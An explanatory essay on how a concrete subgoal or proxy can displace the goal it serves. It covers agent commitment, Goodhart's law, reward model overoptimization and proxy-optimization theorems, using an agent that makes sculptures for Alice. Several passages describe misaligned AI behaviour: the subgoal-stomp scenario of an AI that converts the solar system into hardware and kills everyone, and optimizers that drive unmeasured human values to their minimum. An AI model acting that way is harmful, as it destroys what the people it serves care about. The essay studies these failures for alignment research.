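# Goal refinement by substitution: how a concrete subgoal can take the place of the goal it was meant to serve

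## The sculptor example and the terms it needs

Goal refinement by substitution is a common way of acting on a goal that is too broad to act on directly. An agent, which can be a person, an animal, a computer program or anything else that pursues goals, finds a more concrete goal that seems to bring about the broad one and works on that instead. For example, a hospital manager who wants healthier patients might try to shorten the waiting list, and a student who wants to understand chemistry might try to finish the problem sheet. This usually works, and people probably couldn't get much done without it. It becomes a problem when the concrete goal stops serving the broad one and the agent keeps pursuing it. Psychologists have studied this problem in animals and people. AI researchers worry about it in machines, which get their goals from designers or from training and may end up with only the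 concrete goal.

### The example

An agent wants Alice to be happy. It notices that she is happy when there are new sculptures in the house, so it starts making them. This works until Alice tires of sculptures or the house has no room for more. What does the agent do next?

The example so far leaves out why the agent carves and whether it checks that the carving pleases Alice. Its response to her boredom depends on both. If the agent carves only because it expects to please her, and it keeps checking, then it stops when she gets bored and tries something else, such as cooking dinner or asking what she would like. If it has stopped checking, it keeps carving until somebody reminds it of Alice. If it has come to want sculptures for their own sake, reminding it makes no difference, because it no longer cares whether she is bored. While Alice still enjoys the sculptures, all three agents behave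 the same way, so an observer could not tell them apart.

The *terminal goal* is what the agent wants for its own sake, here Alice's happiness. A *subgoal*, or instrumental goal, is one the agent pursues because it expects this to bring about another goal, here making sculptures. *Refinement* is turning the broad goal into the concrete one. *Substitution* is afterwards acting on the subgoal in place of the goal from day to day, whether or not the agent still checks the link between them. Substitution is fine in itself, because a sculptor who reconsidered Alice's happiness at every stroke would finish very little. *Replacement* is the failure in which the agent still pursues the subgoal when the subgoal no longer serves the terminal goal.

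A *proxy* is a target that someone pursues or measures in place of another because the two have occurred together so far. The sculptures are a proxy for Alice's happiness, but a proxy does not have to be a subgoal. A friend abroad might judge how Alice is doing by counting the sculptures in photographs of the house, without aiming to make any.

### How firmly an agent can hold a subgoal

Computer scientists who write programming languages for agents have had to decide exactly when an agent should let go of a goal. Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, distinguish three kinds of commitment. A blindly committed agent drops a goal only when it believes it has achieved it. A single-minded agent also drops a goal that it judges impossible. An open-minded agent will, in addition, drop a goal whose motivation no longer holds. If the sculptor's subgoal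 is to put a new sculpture in the house every month, the two changes in the story sort these agents out:

| Commitment to the subgoal | Alice tires of sculptures | The house is full |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | keeps carving | keeps carving |
| Single-minded | keeps carving | stops |
| Open-minded | stops | stops |

The single-minded agent looks sensible when it stops in the full house, but its reason for stopping has nothing to do with Alice. It will start again if it gets a bigger house. Single-minded commitment was nevertheless the widely accepted standard in the field. Sardina and Padgham accept that stubbornness may suit a top-level goal, but object to it for a subgoal that the agent adopted only to serve another goal.

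Their own example is an agent who wants to quench her thirst and goes to a shop for a can of soda. The soda has sold out, but the shop has bottled water. An agent written in one existing language might give up on quenching her thirst, while one written in another might wait indefinitely for a soda delivery. The sensible course is to give up on the soda and quench her thirst with the water. This case is easier than the sculptor's because the empty shelf blocks the subgoal, so the agent has to reconsider it. When Alice gets bored, she still has marble and working tools, so nothing blocks the carving, and each finished piece counts as a success by the subgoal's own standard.

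### Means, ends and the word "want"

In a 2007 essay, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes between two kinds of values. He proposes that instrumental values are desirable only on condition of what one expects them to lead to. Someone wants to give their sister penicillin because they expect it to cure her pneumonia; if they expected it to kill her, they would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. Terminal values are desirable without any such condition. Everyday English obscures the difference because people use "want" both for saving the sister and for giving her the drug. Similarly, the sculptor wants Alice to be happy and wants to make sculptures, and the word "want" doesn't show which desire depends on the other.

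Yudkowsky finds a hole in this definition himself. If saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would withhold the penicillin, so even her life seems to be desirable only on a condition. His way out is to leave English behind and write down a decision system with four parts: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function that assigns each outcome a number, and a probability function that gives the chance of each outcome under each action. The system then picks the action with the highest expected utility:

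EU(action) = sum over all outcomes of U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

Suppose the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death has utility 0. If she survives with probability 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, those are also the expected utilities, so the system gives her the drug. The black hole is no longer a puzzle, because an outcome includes everything that follows. "She recovers and then the Earth disappears" is a single outcome with its own utility.

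The sculptor example fits the same scheme. With invented figures, the system assigns utility 1 to Alice being happy and 0 to her being unhappy. It expects her to be happy with probability 0.9 if it carves and 0.3 if it doesn't. Once she tires of sculptures, the probability with carving drops to perhaps 0.2, so the system stops carving. It has no goal of making sculptures to give up, because sculptures were never in its utility function. They affected only the probabilities, which are the system's beliefs about Alice and change as her tastes change.

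Instrumental values have vanished from this simple system. On Yudkowsky's account, they return when an agent cannot evaluate every possible sequence of acts. If some state B tends to lead to C no matter how one reaches B, a planner saves effort by aiming at B and then working out how to get there. An instrumental value is then a stored result that shortens the computation, and the planner should discard it wherever B does not lead to C. For example, a driver who wants to get into the car does not tear off the door with a steam shovel, even though this would count as getting in.

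Yudkowsky thinks people manage this well in ordinary life. A person about to drive to the supermarket for chocolate hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the stock, and stays home. He rarely notices people losing track of plans they devised themselves, and finds the confusion mostly in abstract talk about goals. This is casual observation, and the chocolate is an easy case because the plan is minutes old and the bad news comes all at once. Alice might grow bored gradually over a year, by which time the sculptor has a studio and a reputation. Yudkowsky also writes in the same essay that people probably do not store the whole history of how they came to value things. They have to reconstruct it, with plenty of room for error, by asking whether they would still do one thing if another were different. A sculptor who no longer remembers why they began carving cannot check whether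 it still serves that purpose.

Current software can handle a subgoal well and still be influenced by it when it serves no purpose. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent that succeeded every time at a task in which it needed a key to open a door. In a version with no door, the useless key still influenced the agent's behaviour.

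Yudkowsky's scheme also helps clarify that a terminal goal is about the world rather than the agent's beliefs. He imagines a philosopher who holds that a mother never wants her son to be well, only to believe that he is, because the belief makes her happy. But some mothers would die pushing a son out of the path of a truck, and they would not live to enjoy that belief. Such a mother has to picture her son alive in order to choose, but she uses the picture to choose an outcome in which he lives. Similarly, if the sculptor's terminal goal were to believe that Alice is happy, a convincing forged photograph would do as well as a happy Alice.

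### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical feedback, has its own pair of words for the distinction. *Reward* is what a state is worth in itself. *Value* is what it is worth counting everything that the agent expects to follow from it:

V(state) = r(state) + expected sum of the rewards in later states

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a paper on machines that learn people's goals from their choices, represents a person's terminal goals with the reward function. In the sculptor's case, a happy Alice has a reward of 1 and a sculpture has a reward of 0. If a new sculpture leads to one happy Alice with probability 0.9, and no other reward follows, the sculpture's value is 0.9. A block of marble that is certain to become that sculpture also has a value of 0.9.

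The sum of these numbers is not meaningful. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in an online reference work, explains that terminal value usually belongs to a single event regardless of what happens later, while instrumental value depends on an event's future, so a sum over events may count the same good several times. Adding the values for the marble, the sculpture and happy Alice gives 0.9 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.8, even though the only good produced is one happy Alice.

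*Conflation* is the mistake of treating the value of a state as if it were its reward, and so a means as if it were an end. An agent that records 0.9 as the reward for a sculpture will credit itself with 90 for a hundred sculptures in a house that Alice has moved out of. The error is invisible at first because 0.9 was a good estimate of the sculpture's value when the agent made it. But the reward stays at 0.9 even after Alice loses interest, when the value should fall.

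### Subgoal stomp

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design for a benevolent machine, contains an early description of this failure in AI. Yudkowsky calls a terminal goal a "supergoal" and uses "subgoal stomp" for the case in which a subgoal takes the place of the supergoal it was meant to serve.

In the kind of goal system Yudkowsky describes, an event gets its desirability from the goal it is predicted to lead to. In one example, a goal has a desirability of 14.81 and an event has an 83% chance of leading to it, so the event's desirability is 83% of 14.81, or 12.29. If the goal's desirability drops to 10.06, the event's drops to 8.35. If the event no longer leads to the goal, it inherits no desirability from the goal. A subgoal that overrides its own supergoal would be a kind of syntax error in such a system, so Yudkowsky asks how it could happen at all.

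In his scenario, somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers. To get enough computing power, the AI converts all the matter in the solar system into hardware, killing everyone, including the person who wanted the answer. He sees two obvious ways this could happen. The AI may have the right supergoal but lack the knowledge, or not use enough computation, to foresee what the conversion would do to people. Or the designers may have taken solving the problem, which was a subgoal for them, and made it the AI's supergoal without the context that made it worth pursuing, such as the need for somebody to receive the solution.

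A later wiki page, *Subgoal Stomp*, also attributes the problem to a mistake by the designers, but it describes a different failure inside the agent, in which a bug turns a subgoal into a supergoal. The page treats the term as another name for "goal displacement". Its human example is a person who sets out to get rich in order to live better and, after years of work, cares only about money. Better foresight would correct Yudkowsky's short-sighted AI, which still has its supergoal, but it may not change the workaholic, who may see clearly that the money no longer buys a better life and keep earning it anyway.

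Some of the lesser variants Yudkowsky lists are closer than either of these to the sculptor who has not noticed that Alice is bored. A subgoal can go out of date because a change higher up has not yet reached it. A habit can also form around a subgoal and operate where it makes no sense. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who asks an AI the time between 6:22 and 6:53 every evening for eight weeks, then asks at 7:13 and hears "six-thirteen". He also considers an AI that has permanently achieved its goal. Every action is now equally pointless, but if this change has not spread through the whole system, the AI may lock on to a leftover subgoal still labeled "valid".

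The sculptor example can also illustrate the designers' mistake. Suppose Alice's brother wants her to be happy, so he builds a robot and gives it the goal of making sculptures. When Alice tires of sculptures, the robot keeps making them. It is still doing what it was built to do, because only her brother had the goal of making her happy. People can make the same mistake when they set goals for other people. The wiki page describes a software manager who pays staff a bonus for every bug they find and fix, and ends up with a supply of bugs that are easy to find and fix.

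*The technical alignment problem*, the tenth part of the series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, makes a similar distinction in terms of reward and value. The reward function may not match what the designers want, as when the brother rewards sculptures. Or the reward function may be right, but the system's learned estimate of which plans lead to reward may be wrong, as when a robot rewarded only for Alice's happiness still gives a high rating to every plan that includes a sculpture.

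In all these cases Alice's house fills with sculptures she does not want, but the causes have little in common, and later sections discuss them separately. An agent can come to want a means for its own sake, which is called intrinsification. A machine that learns from human choices can mistake a person's means for their ends. Training can also leave an agent with only the subgoal. This possibility is relevant to what the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value concretization, in which an agent's values become more specific and narrower in scope.

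## When a concrete subgoal serves the goal behind it

The sculptor can make the goal of Alice's happiness more concrete, and so easier to act on, in two ways. They can decide what her happiness consists in, such as enjoying her evenings at home, or they can look for something that causes it, such as new sculptures. They could be mistaken in either case, but the two kinds of mistake need different checks.

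### What the goal consists in

Aristotle wrote about choosing what is "toward the end", and Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds two meanings in the phrase. A thing can be toward an end because it causes that end, as a drug causes pain relief, or because it is a constituent of the end, meaning that its existence already counts as achieving the end in part or in full. A sculpture is at best a cause of Alice's happiness, while an evening that she enjoys is part of her happiness.

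Philosophers use the word *specification* for the step from a vague end to a more definite version of it. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, shows why this step is needed with the example of Aramis, a transport system in which French public bodies and their main contractor invested about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. A passenger would sit down, enter a destination and travel there without changes or stops. A commuter might well want such a system, but no supplier could have bid on a part until somebody decided exactly what to build. "Make Alice happy" is just as vague, and the sculptor can't look for means until they have some idea of what would count as success.

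Philosophers disagree about whether people can reason their way to such a decision. Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001) defines instrumentalism as the doctrine that the choice of means can be more or less rational but the ends can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* traces this view to David Hume. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Aurel Kolnai took nearly the opposite position in 1962, that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends.

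Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, treats specification as an alternative both to deducing an action from a rule and to reasoning from ends to means. He raises the objection that even if people do change their ends while they deliberate, the change may not be rational. His dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, partly answers this by pointing out that an agent's other ends bear on how best to specify a given end. Suppose the sculptor considers specifying Alice's happiness as never hearing bad news. If they also value honesty, they have a reason to reject this version that doesn't depend on causal relations.

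An instrumentalist could reply that the sculptor is only weighing one given end against another. That may be right, but the sculptor still has to settle what the end is before evidence about means is useful. O'Connell (2024), in *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought*, goes further and argues that an agent's conception of the end directly shapes what counts as a means to it. If Alice's happiness consists in a cheerful mood, a pill that keeps her cheerful whatever happens to her is a better means than any sculpture. If it consists in enjoying the life she actually has, the pill may not be a means at all. Evidence about the pill's effects can't settle which conception is right.

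A bad specification is harder to catch than a bad guess about causes. If sculptures don't make Alice happy, the sculptor can find out by watching her, but not if the sculptor has decided that happiness means smiling a lot. Then her smiles will count as success even if she is unhappy. A related problem arises for machines that learn what people want from their choices, because a person may make the same choice whether the thing chosen is part of what they want or only a way to get it.

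Unlike most ends, happiness also has no finishing point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes the philosopher Candace Vogler's view that a step is rational if it leads toward the point where the action ends. On this view, someone who has finished making a salad but obsessively keeps chopping nuts is irrational. Making Alice happy is never finished, so making another sculpture never becomes as clearly pointless as chopping those extra nuts.

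### Subgoals plus assumptions

Suppose the sculptor settles on evenings at home that Alice enjoys. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system has to achieve, has a strict test for whether a supply of new sculptures is enough to produce them. Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000) describe the test in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* as part of a method called KAOS. Engineers start with a broad goal and keep asking how to achieve it until a single person, device or program can take on each remaining subgoal. They also ask why a requirement is needed, to find the goal behind it.

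At each step the subgoals must together entail the parent goal, so that it would be a contradiction for all of them to hold and the goal to fail:

subgoals + assumptions + known facts about the domain ⊨ goal

The assumptions are conditions that depend on something outside the software, and the engineers generally can't enforce them. The known facts, or domain properties, include physical laws and regulations that hold regardless of what the engineers build.

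An *obstacle* is a condition that is consistent with the known facts and, together with them, implies that a goal or an assumption fails. Van Lamsweerde and Letier work through an example based on a real aircraft incident. The goal is that reverse thrust is available whenever the plane is moving on the runway. The engineers divide it into an assumption, that the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving on the runway, and a software requirement, that reverse thrust is available whenever the wheels turn. Together, these entail the goal. But the wheels don't turn if they are not out, if they are blocked, or if the plane is aquaplaning on a wet runway. The software can then meet its requirement while the pilot has no reverse thrust.

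The sculptor can be in the same position. Let the goal be that Alice enjoys her evenings at home every month, and the subgoal that the sculptor puts a new piece in her living room every month. The goal follows only with some further assumptions, and each of them has its own obstacles:

| Assumption | Obstacles |
|---|---|
| Alice is at home in the evenings and sees the new piece | She moves out, works nights or stops using the living room |
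| She enjoys new sculptures | She tires of them, or dislikes the sculptor's new style |
| Enjoying a new sculpture is enough for a good evening, if carving does no harm | She is ill, grieving or worried about money |
| Carving does no harm that spoils the evening | The room fills up, the dust gets everywhere, or the sculptor is too busy to have dinner with her |

None of these stops the sculptor from delivering a piece every month, except perhaps a room too full for another. Strictly speaking, "Alice tires of sculptures" is an obstacle to an assumption and not to her happiness, because she may still have a lovely evening with friends. But once she tires of them, delivering a sculpture no longer entails that she is happy, and any good evenings she has are independent of the carving.

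Van Lamsweerde and Letier call a set of obstacles complete if the goal follows from the known facts once every obstacle in the set is absent. In the runway example, the three obstacles are a complete set only if the engineers know that wheels will turn when they are out, unblocked and not aquaplaning. Completeness therefore depends on what people know about the domain. The sculptor's table may list every way they understand for a sculpture to fail to please Alice and still omit the one that matters.

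When engineers find an obstacle, they can try to prevent it, reduce it, tolerate it and repair the damage, or weaken a goal that was too ideal. They can also replace the obstructed subgoal with another that serves the same parent goal. Van Lamsweerde and Letier call this "goal substitution", which is different from acting on a subgoal in place of its goal. For example, if Alice gets bored with marble, the sculptor could cook dinner instead.

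Entailment is a demanding standard for a goal that depends on another person's mood. No list of assumptions will guarantee Alice a good evening, and the sculptor would probably be content with good odds. Entailment can also be too lenient. If Alice enjoys every evening at home whatever anyone does, her enjoyment follows from that fact plus any subgoal, including one about sculptures. When van Lamsweerde and Letier break an obstacle into parts, they generally add a minimality condition, which requires that the obstacle no longer follow if any part is left out. The same condition is useful for goals, where it would test whether Alice's enjoyment still follows without the subgoal about sculptures.

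### Sculptures that make no difference

Suppose the agent hasn't started carving yet. A gallery lends Alice new pieces and delivers them mostly on her days off. The agent keeps a diary for 100 days, half of them free days and half workdays, and finds this:

| | Happy, with new sculptures | Happy, without |
|---|---|---|
| Free days | 36 of 40 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Workdays | 3 of 10 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
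| All days | 39 of 50 (78%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |

Having the day off makes Alice happy. She is happy on 90% of free days and 30% of workdays, with or without new sculptures. The bottom row looks like a good reason to take up carving, since she is happy on 78% of days with new sculptures and only 42% of the others. But that gap exists because the gallery's van tends to come on her days off.

If the agent now puts a new sculpture in the house every day, the bottom row suggests 78 happy days out of 100. In fact Alice will be happy on 90% of the 50 free days and 30% of the 50 workdays:

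0.9 × 50 + 0.3 × 50 = 60

She was already happy on 39 + 21 = 60 days before the agent touched a chisel.

The correlation was still real, and it was useful to somebody who didn't interfere with the sculptures. A friend abroad who saw a new one in a photograph was right to think that Alice was probably having a good day. The agent's carving makes no difference to Alice, but once it supplies sculptures every day, every photograph shows one, and the friend can no longer tell from the photographs how she is doing.

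This is a case of *Goodhart's law*. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that an observed statistical regularity tends "to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. The diary is an example of *causal* Goodhart, in which the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so changing the proxy may not advance the goal.

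*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Developers often train these models against a reward model, which has learned to score answers roughly as people would. Informative answers may tend to be both good and long, so the reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality. If it does, selecting for high scores will produce longer answers that are no better.

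The agent could have discovered the problem by comparing days with and without a new sculpture, looking at free days and workdays separately. But this works only if the agent thinks to sort the days that way, and the real cause might be something it never recorded, such as a phone call from Alice's sister. Tossing a coin each morning and putting out a new sculpture only on heads is more reliable. The coin is unrelated to Alice's calendar or her sister, so over enough days she will be happy about 60% of the time whether the coin lands heads or tails. A system can't learn from this comparison if its training never separates the sculptures from the happiness.

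### Sculptures that help up to a point

Now suppose that sculptures really do make Alice happy, but only in moderation. Let her happiness from n sculptures be

h(n) = 12n − n²

The agent tries zero to four sculptures and records 0, 11, 20, 27 and 32. The straight line that best fits these five results is 2 + 8n, and it is never off by more than 2. An agent who isn't looking for a curve could reasonably conclude that each sculpture adds about 8 units of happiness. The line and the truth then part company:

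| Sculptures | Straight-line forecast | Alice's happiness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 20 |
| 4 | 34 | 32 |
| 6 | 50 | 36 |
| 8 | 66 | 32 |
| 12 | 98 | 0 |
| 20 | 162 | −160 |

Alice is happiest with six sculptures. A seventh lowers her happiness from 36 to 35. With twelve she is no better off than with none, and with more than twelve she is worse off.

This is *extremal* Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* describes it as optimization pushing an agent outside the range in which the correlation holds, and compares it to the difference between interpolating within one's data and extrapolating beyond them. The coin toss doesn't help here. If the agent randomly assigned Alice between zero and four sculptures, it would correctly find a strong effect, but it would be wrong to assume that a result for four sculptures also holds for twenty.

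The first four sculptures added 11, 9, 7 and 5 to Alice's happiness. Each added two less than the one before, so an agent who noticed this could have predicted the peak at six. With real measurements of someone's mood, noise could easily hide the pattern. The agent could also miss the peak by comparing the current number of sculptures only with having none. With nine sculptures, Alice's happiness is 27, much higher than with none. An agent who makes only this comparison will conclude that the sculptures are worth having until there are twelve, although each one after the sixth has made her less happy.

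In the diary the extra sculptures are useless, while in the second example too many of them do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call it *weak* Goodhart when over-optimizing a measure is useless for the true goal and *strong* Goodhart when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, roughly how probable very large gaps are. When that tail is long, pushing the measure higher can harm the true goal.

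The other two forms on Manheim and Garrabrant's list are *regressional* and *adversarial* Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect correlation between the proxy and the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and describes this form as the easiest to beat, because an agent can use Bayes' rule to account for the imperfect correlation. In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the proxy. If a gallery learns that the agent buys whatever Alice stands in front of longest, the gallery might put the heater next to its most expensive pieces.

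### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

The formula 12n − n² doesn't explain why the seventh sculpture does harm. One likely reason is that sculptures use up other things Alice cares about, such as floor space, quiet and the sculptor's company. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of this, in which a person wants a robot to improve the world but gives it an incomplete goal because they can describe only part of what they care about.

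In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about. More of any attribute is better, other things being equal. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The robot's proxy covers only some of the attributes and rises with each one it covers. The robot keeps changing the world to push the proxy toward its maximum, and the person knows nothing else about how the robot will behave.

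The first result is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. Suppose the robot has settled on a state in which some missing attribute, say the sculptor's time with Alice, is still above its minimum. The robot could raise the proxy by cutting that time a little and putting the freed resources into carving, so it had not reached the maximum. Time with Alice uses resources without raising the proxy, so the robot would cut it even without disliking her company or having any notion of it.

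Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more costly, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, total utility rises, levels off and then falls. Total utility is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100, so the best possible outcome is 5 units of each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, maximizing the proxy gives about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each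 time the person ended up worse off than at the start.

Driving the missing attributes to their minimum might be tolerable. The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which it is disastrous. For any given level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a *compact* set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad. If this condition holds and at least one missing attribute can fall low enough, maximizing the proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. Without compactness, eventual harm is not guaranteed.

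Compactness can arise in fairly ordinary circumstances. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources needed to produce that increase. If sensitivity falls toward zero as the attribute grows, and some technical conditions hold, the set is compact. For example, a first sculpture adds a lot to a bare house, but a fortieth adds very little and takes just as much marble and time.

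Two changes to the model remove the guarantee of harm. If the robot keeps every attribute missing from the proxy unchanged, and the proxy values the remaining attributes as the person does, then any gain in the proxy is a real gain. For the sculptor, this would mean carving only with time, money and space that Alice would never have missed. This is difficult because the robot has to protect many things nobody has told it about.

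The other change is to let the person update the proxy. This doesn't help if the robot might destroy much of what the person values for a tiny gain in the proxy. The safest policy then is to switch it off at once. But updates can help if the robot is efficient, meaning it sacrifices something only when the proxy gains from it. With such a robot, each step makes the person better off if the proxy always consists of the attributes that are currently most sensitive and the robot moves slowly compared with the updates. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two changes. The proxy then consists of the most and least sensitive attributes, the robot holds everything else fixed, and repeated updates lead to the best possible state.

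### When maximizing a proxy ends badly

How often do real proxies meet the conditions of the theorem? The philosopher Sven Neth thinks that compactness is the wrong condition, although he agrees that maximizing a proxy is often harmful. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming paper, works with a small example in which the world has two features, x and y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can go below zero, and the resource limit is

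2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Neth suggests happiness and beauty as the features. For the sculptor, x can be art in the house and y can be company, and Alice's happiness is their sum. The best feasible state has about 3.32 units of each, for a total of 6.64. A sculptor who counts only art ends up with about 4.25 units of art and no company.

Whether this is a failure depends on where the sculptor started. Alice's happiness falls from 6 to 4.25 if she had 3 units of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if she had only 2. The example satisfies compactness in both cases, so compactness doesn't distinguish them. Alice ends up better off in the second case because company can't go below zero. The theorem guarantees harm only if this lower limit is low enough, and Neth finds compactness too weak in this respect.

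Neth also finds compactness too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit. Suppose there is a limit to how unhappy Alice can be. Neth models this by mapping the sum x + y to a value between 0 and 1, with higher sums getting higher values. Compactness now fails, yet the sculptor who counts only art still ends up in the same corner. Alice also ranks the states as she did before, so if neglecting company was a mistake then, it still is.

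Neth proposes two conditions in place of compactness:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state that is best by the true standard, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: some missing feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today.

Under Minimal Balance, maximizing the proxy can't lead to the best outcome, because it drives every feature the proxy leaves out to its minimum, but it can still be an improvement. Under Actual Balance, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. If Alice starts with 3 units each of art and company, Actual Balance holds, because a life with no company can't score above 4.25 and she already scores 6. If she starts with 2 of each, it fails, and the sculptor who counts only art leaves her slightly better off. Actual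 Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, so the sculptor doesn't have to put a number on Alice's happiness.

These conditions seem a better guide to ordinary cases than compactness. The sculptor can judge whether carving will end badly by asking whether Alice has something now that carving would eventually take away, and whether any number of sculptures would make up for losing it. They don't need to ask whether her misery could grow without limit. Neth's example is an academic department that maximizes its number of publications. The department may gain from letting the significance of each paper fall slightly, but if significance falls to the minimum, no number of papers will make up for it.

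Proxies can also be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. Putting everything into y gives a utility of 10, the highest possible. Similarly, if art gave Alice twice as much happiness as company for the same effort, however much art she already had, a sculptor who ignored company would make her as happy as possible.

Neth also defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the utility of the best feasible state minus the utility of the state the proxy leads to. In the first example, it is about 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.4. *Actual proxy loss* is current utility minus the utility of the state the proxy leads to. It is 1.75 if Alice starts with 3 units each of art and company, and −0.25, a gain, if she starts with 2 of each. The ideal loss is also the most utility worth giving up to find and pursue the true goal. If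 long conversations with Alice about what she wants would use up less than 2.4 units, the sculptor should have them. If they would use up more, counting sculptures is the better policy, even though it ignores how much company she has.

Neth's main analysis, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, concerns *subset proxies*, which leave out some of what matters. A sculptor who pursues one constituent of Alice's happiness, in Wiggins's sense, and forgets the rest has a subset proxy. But sculptures are better described as a *correlated proxy*, something that tends to accompany her happiness without being part of it. The result about missing features still covers this case, because its proof assumes only that the proxy increases with the features it includes. If the agent counts only sculptures, and Alice's happiness competes with them for resources, then her happiness is one of the missing features.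 Neth suggests that this may explain why correlations disappear under optimization.

A proxy can even include everything that matters and still lead to the worst possible outcome. Suppose Alice gets 1 unit of happiness from each hour the sculptor spends carving and 3 from each hour of company. The sculptor knows that she values both but thinks carving is worth 2 and company 1. With ten hours to fill, the sculptor spends all ten carving. Alice gets 10 units, the lowest possible total, when ten hours of company would have given her 30. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to agents that care about all the same attributes as people. It finds conditions under which some proxies still assign their highest value to the state that is worst by human standards.

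Neth's results all concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins. Maximizing a proxy may help for years first, or outside events may keep the agent from ever reaching the maximum. Neth thinks it would be foolish to count on either. He worries more about AI systems than about individual people, because developers optimize the systems heavily in training and may deploy them on a very large scale.

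Neth also doubts Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of updating the proxy. Choosing the right attributes at each step requires measuring all of them and knowing how much each contributes to true utility, and a person who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth prefers a more modest policy, "chill optimization", which is to use the best proxy available, stop as soon as things get worse, and then look for a better one. This requires knowing only whether true utility is going up or down, but even that can be hard, because the damage may come late or have another cause. If the seventh sculpture arrives in the week that Alice loses her job, the sculptor can't easily tell which has upset her.

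With the formula 12n − n², this policy works very well. The seventh sculpture lowers Alice's happiness from 36 to 35, so the sculptor stops just one unit below the maximum. The policy doesn't help the agent with the diary, because Alice is happy on 60 days out of 100 both before and after the carving starts. Nothing gets worse, so the agent never has a reason to stop. To find out that the work is pointless, it would have to skip the sculptures on some days and see whether she is less happy.

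## How a means comes to be wanted for its own sake

Intrinsification is the change from carving sculptures for Alice to wanting the sculptures themselves. A sculptor who skips a few days of carving to see whether Alice misses it must still be carving for her, because one who wanted sculptures for their own sake would have no reason to check. Intrinsification is easy to confuse with an outdated expectation. An agent that remembers how good sculptures used to be may keep carving because it hasn't yet learned that Alice is bored with them, but it will stop after enough disappointing sculptures.

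### How a learner stores value

*Temporal-difference learning*, a central method in reinforcement learning, shows how a sculpture with no reward of its own acquires value. The learner keeps a number V for each state, which is its current estimate of the state's value. Each time it passes from a state s to the next state s′, it adjusts the number for s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r(s) + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

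Here r(s) is the reward in state s. The expression in square brackets is the error, which is the value the learner now has reason to expect from s minus the value it had stored. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this error that the learner corrects each time. The discount γ, also between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The examples below set γ to 1, so it has no effect.

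The learner doesn't wait to see how everything turns out. It relies on its stored number for the next state, which may itself be a poor estimate. Suppose a robot buys a block of marble and makes a sculpture, and Alice smiles. The smile has a reward of 1, while the marble and the sculpture have rewards of 0. If every number starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, the robot's estimates after each round are:

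| Round | Marble | Sculpture | Smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.313 | 0.688 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.813 | 0.969 |

After one round only the smile has any value, because it had none yet when the robot finished its first sculpture. In round 2 the sculpture leads to a smile with a stored value of 0.5, so the sculpture's own value rises to 0.25. The marble first gains value in round 3. If Alice smiles every time, all three values approach 1. If she smiles at nine sculptures in ten and the learning rate is small, the sculpture's value will hover around 0.9.

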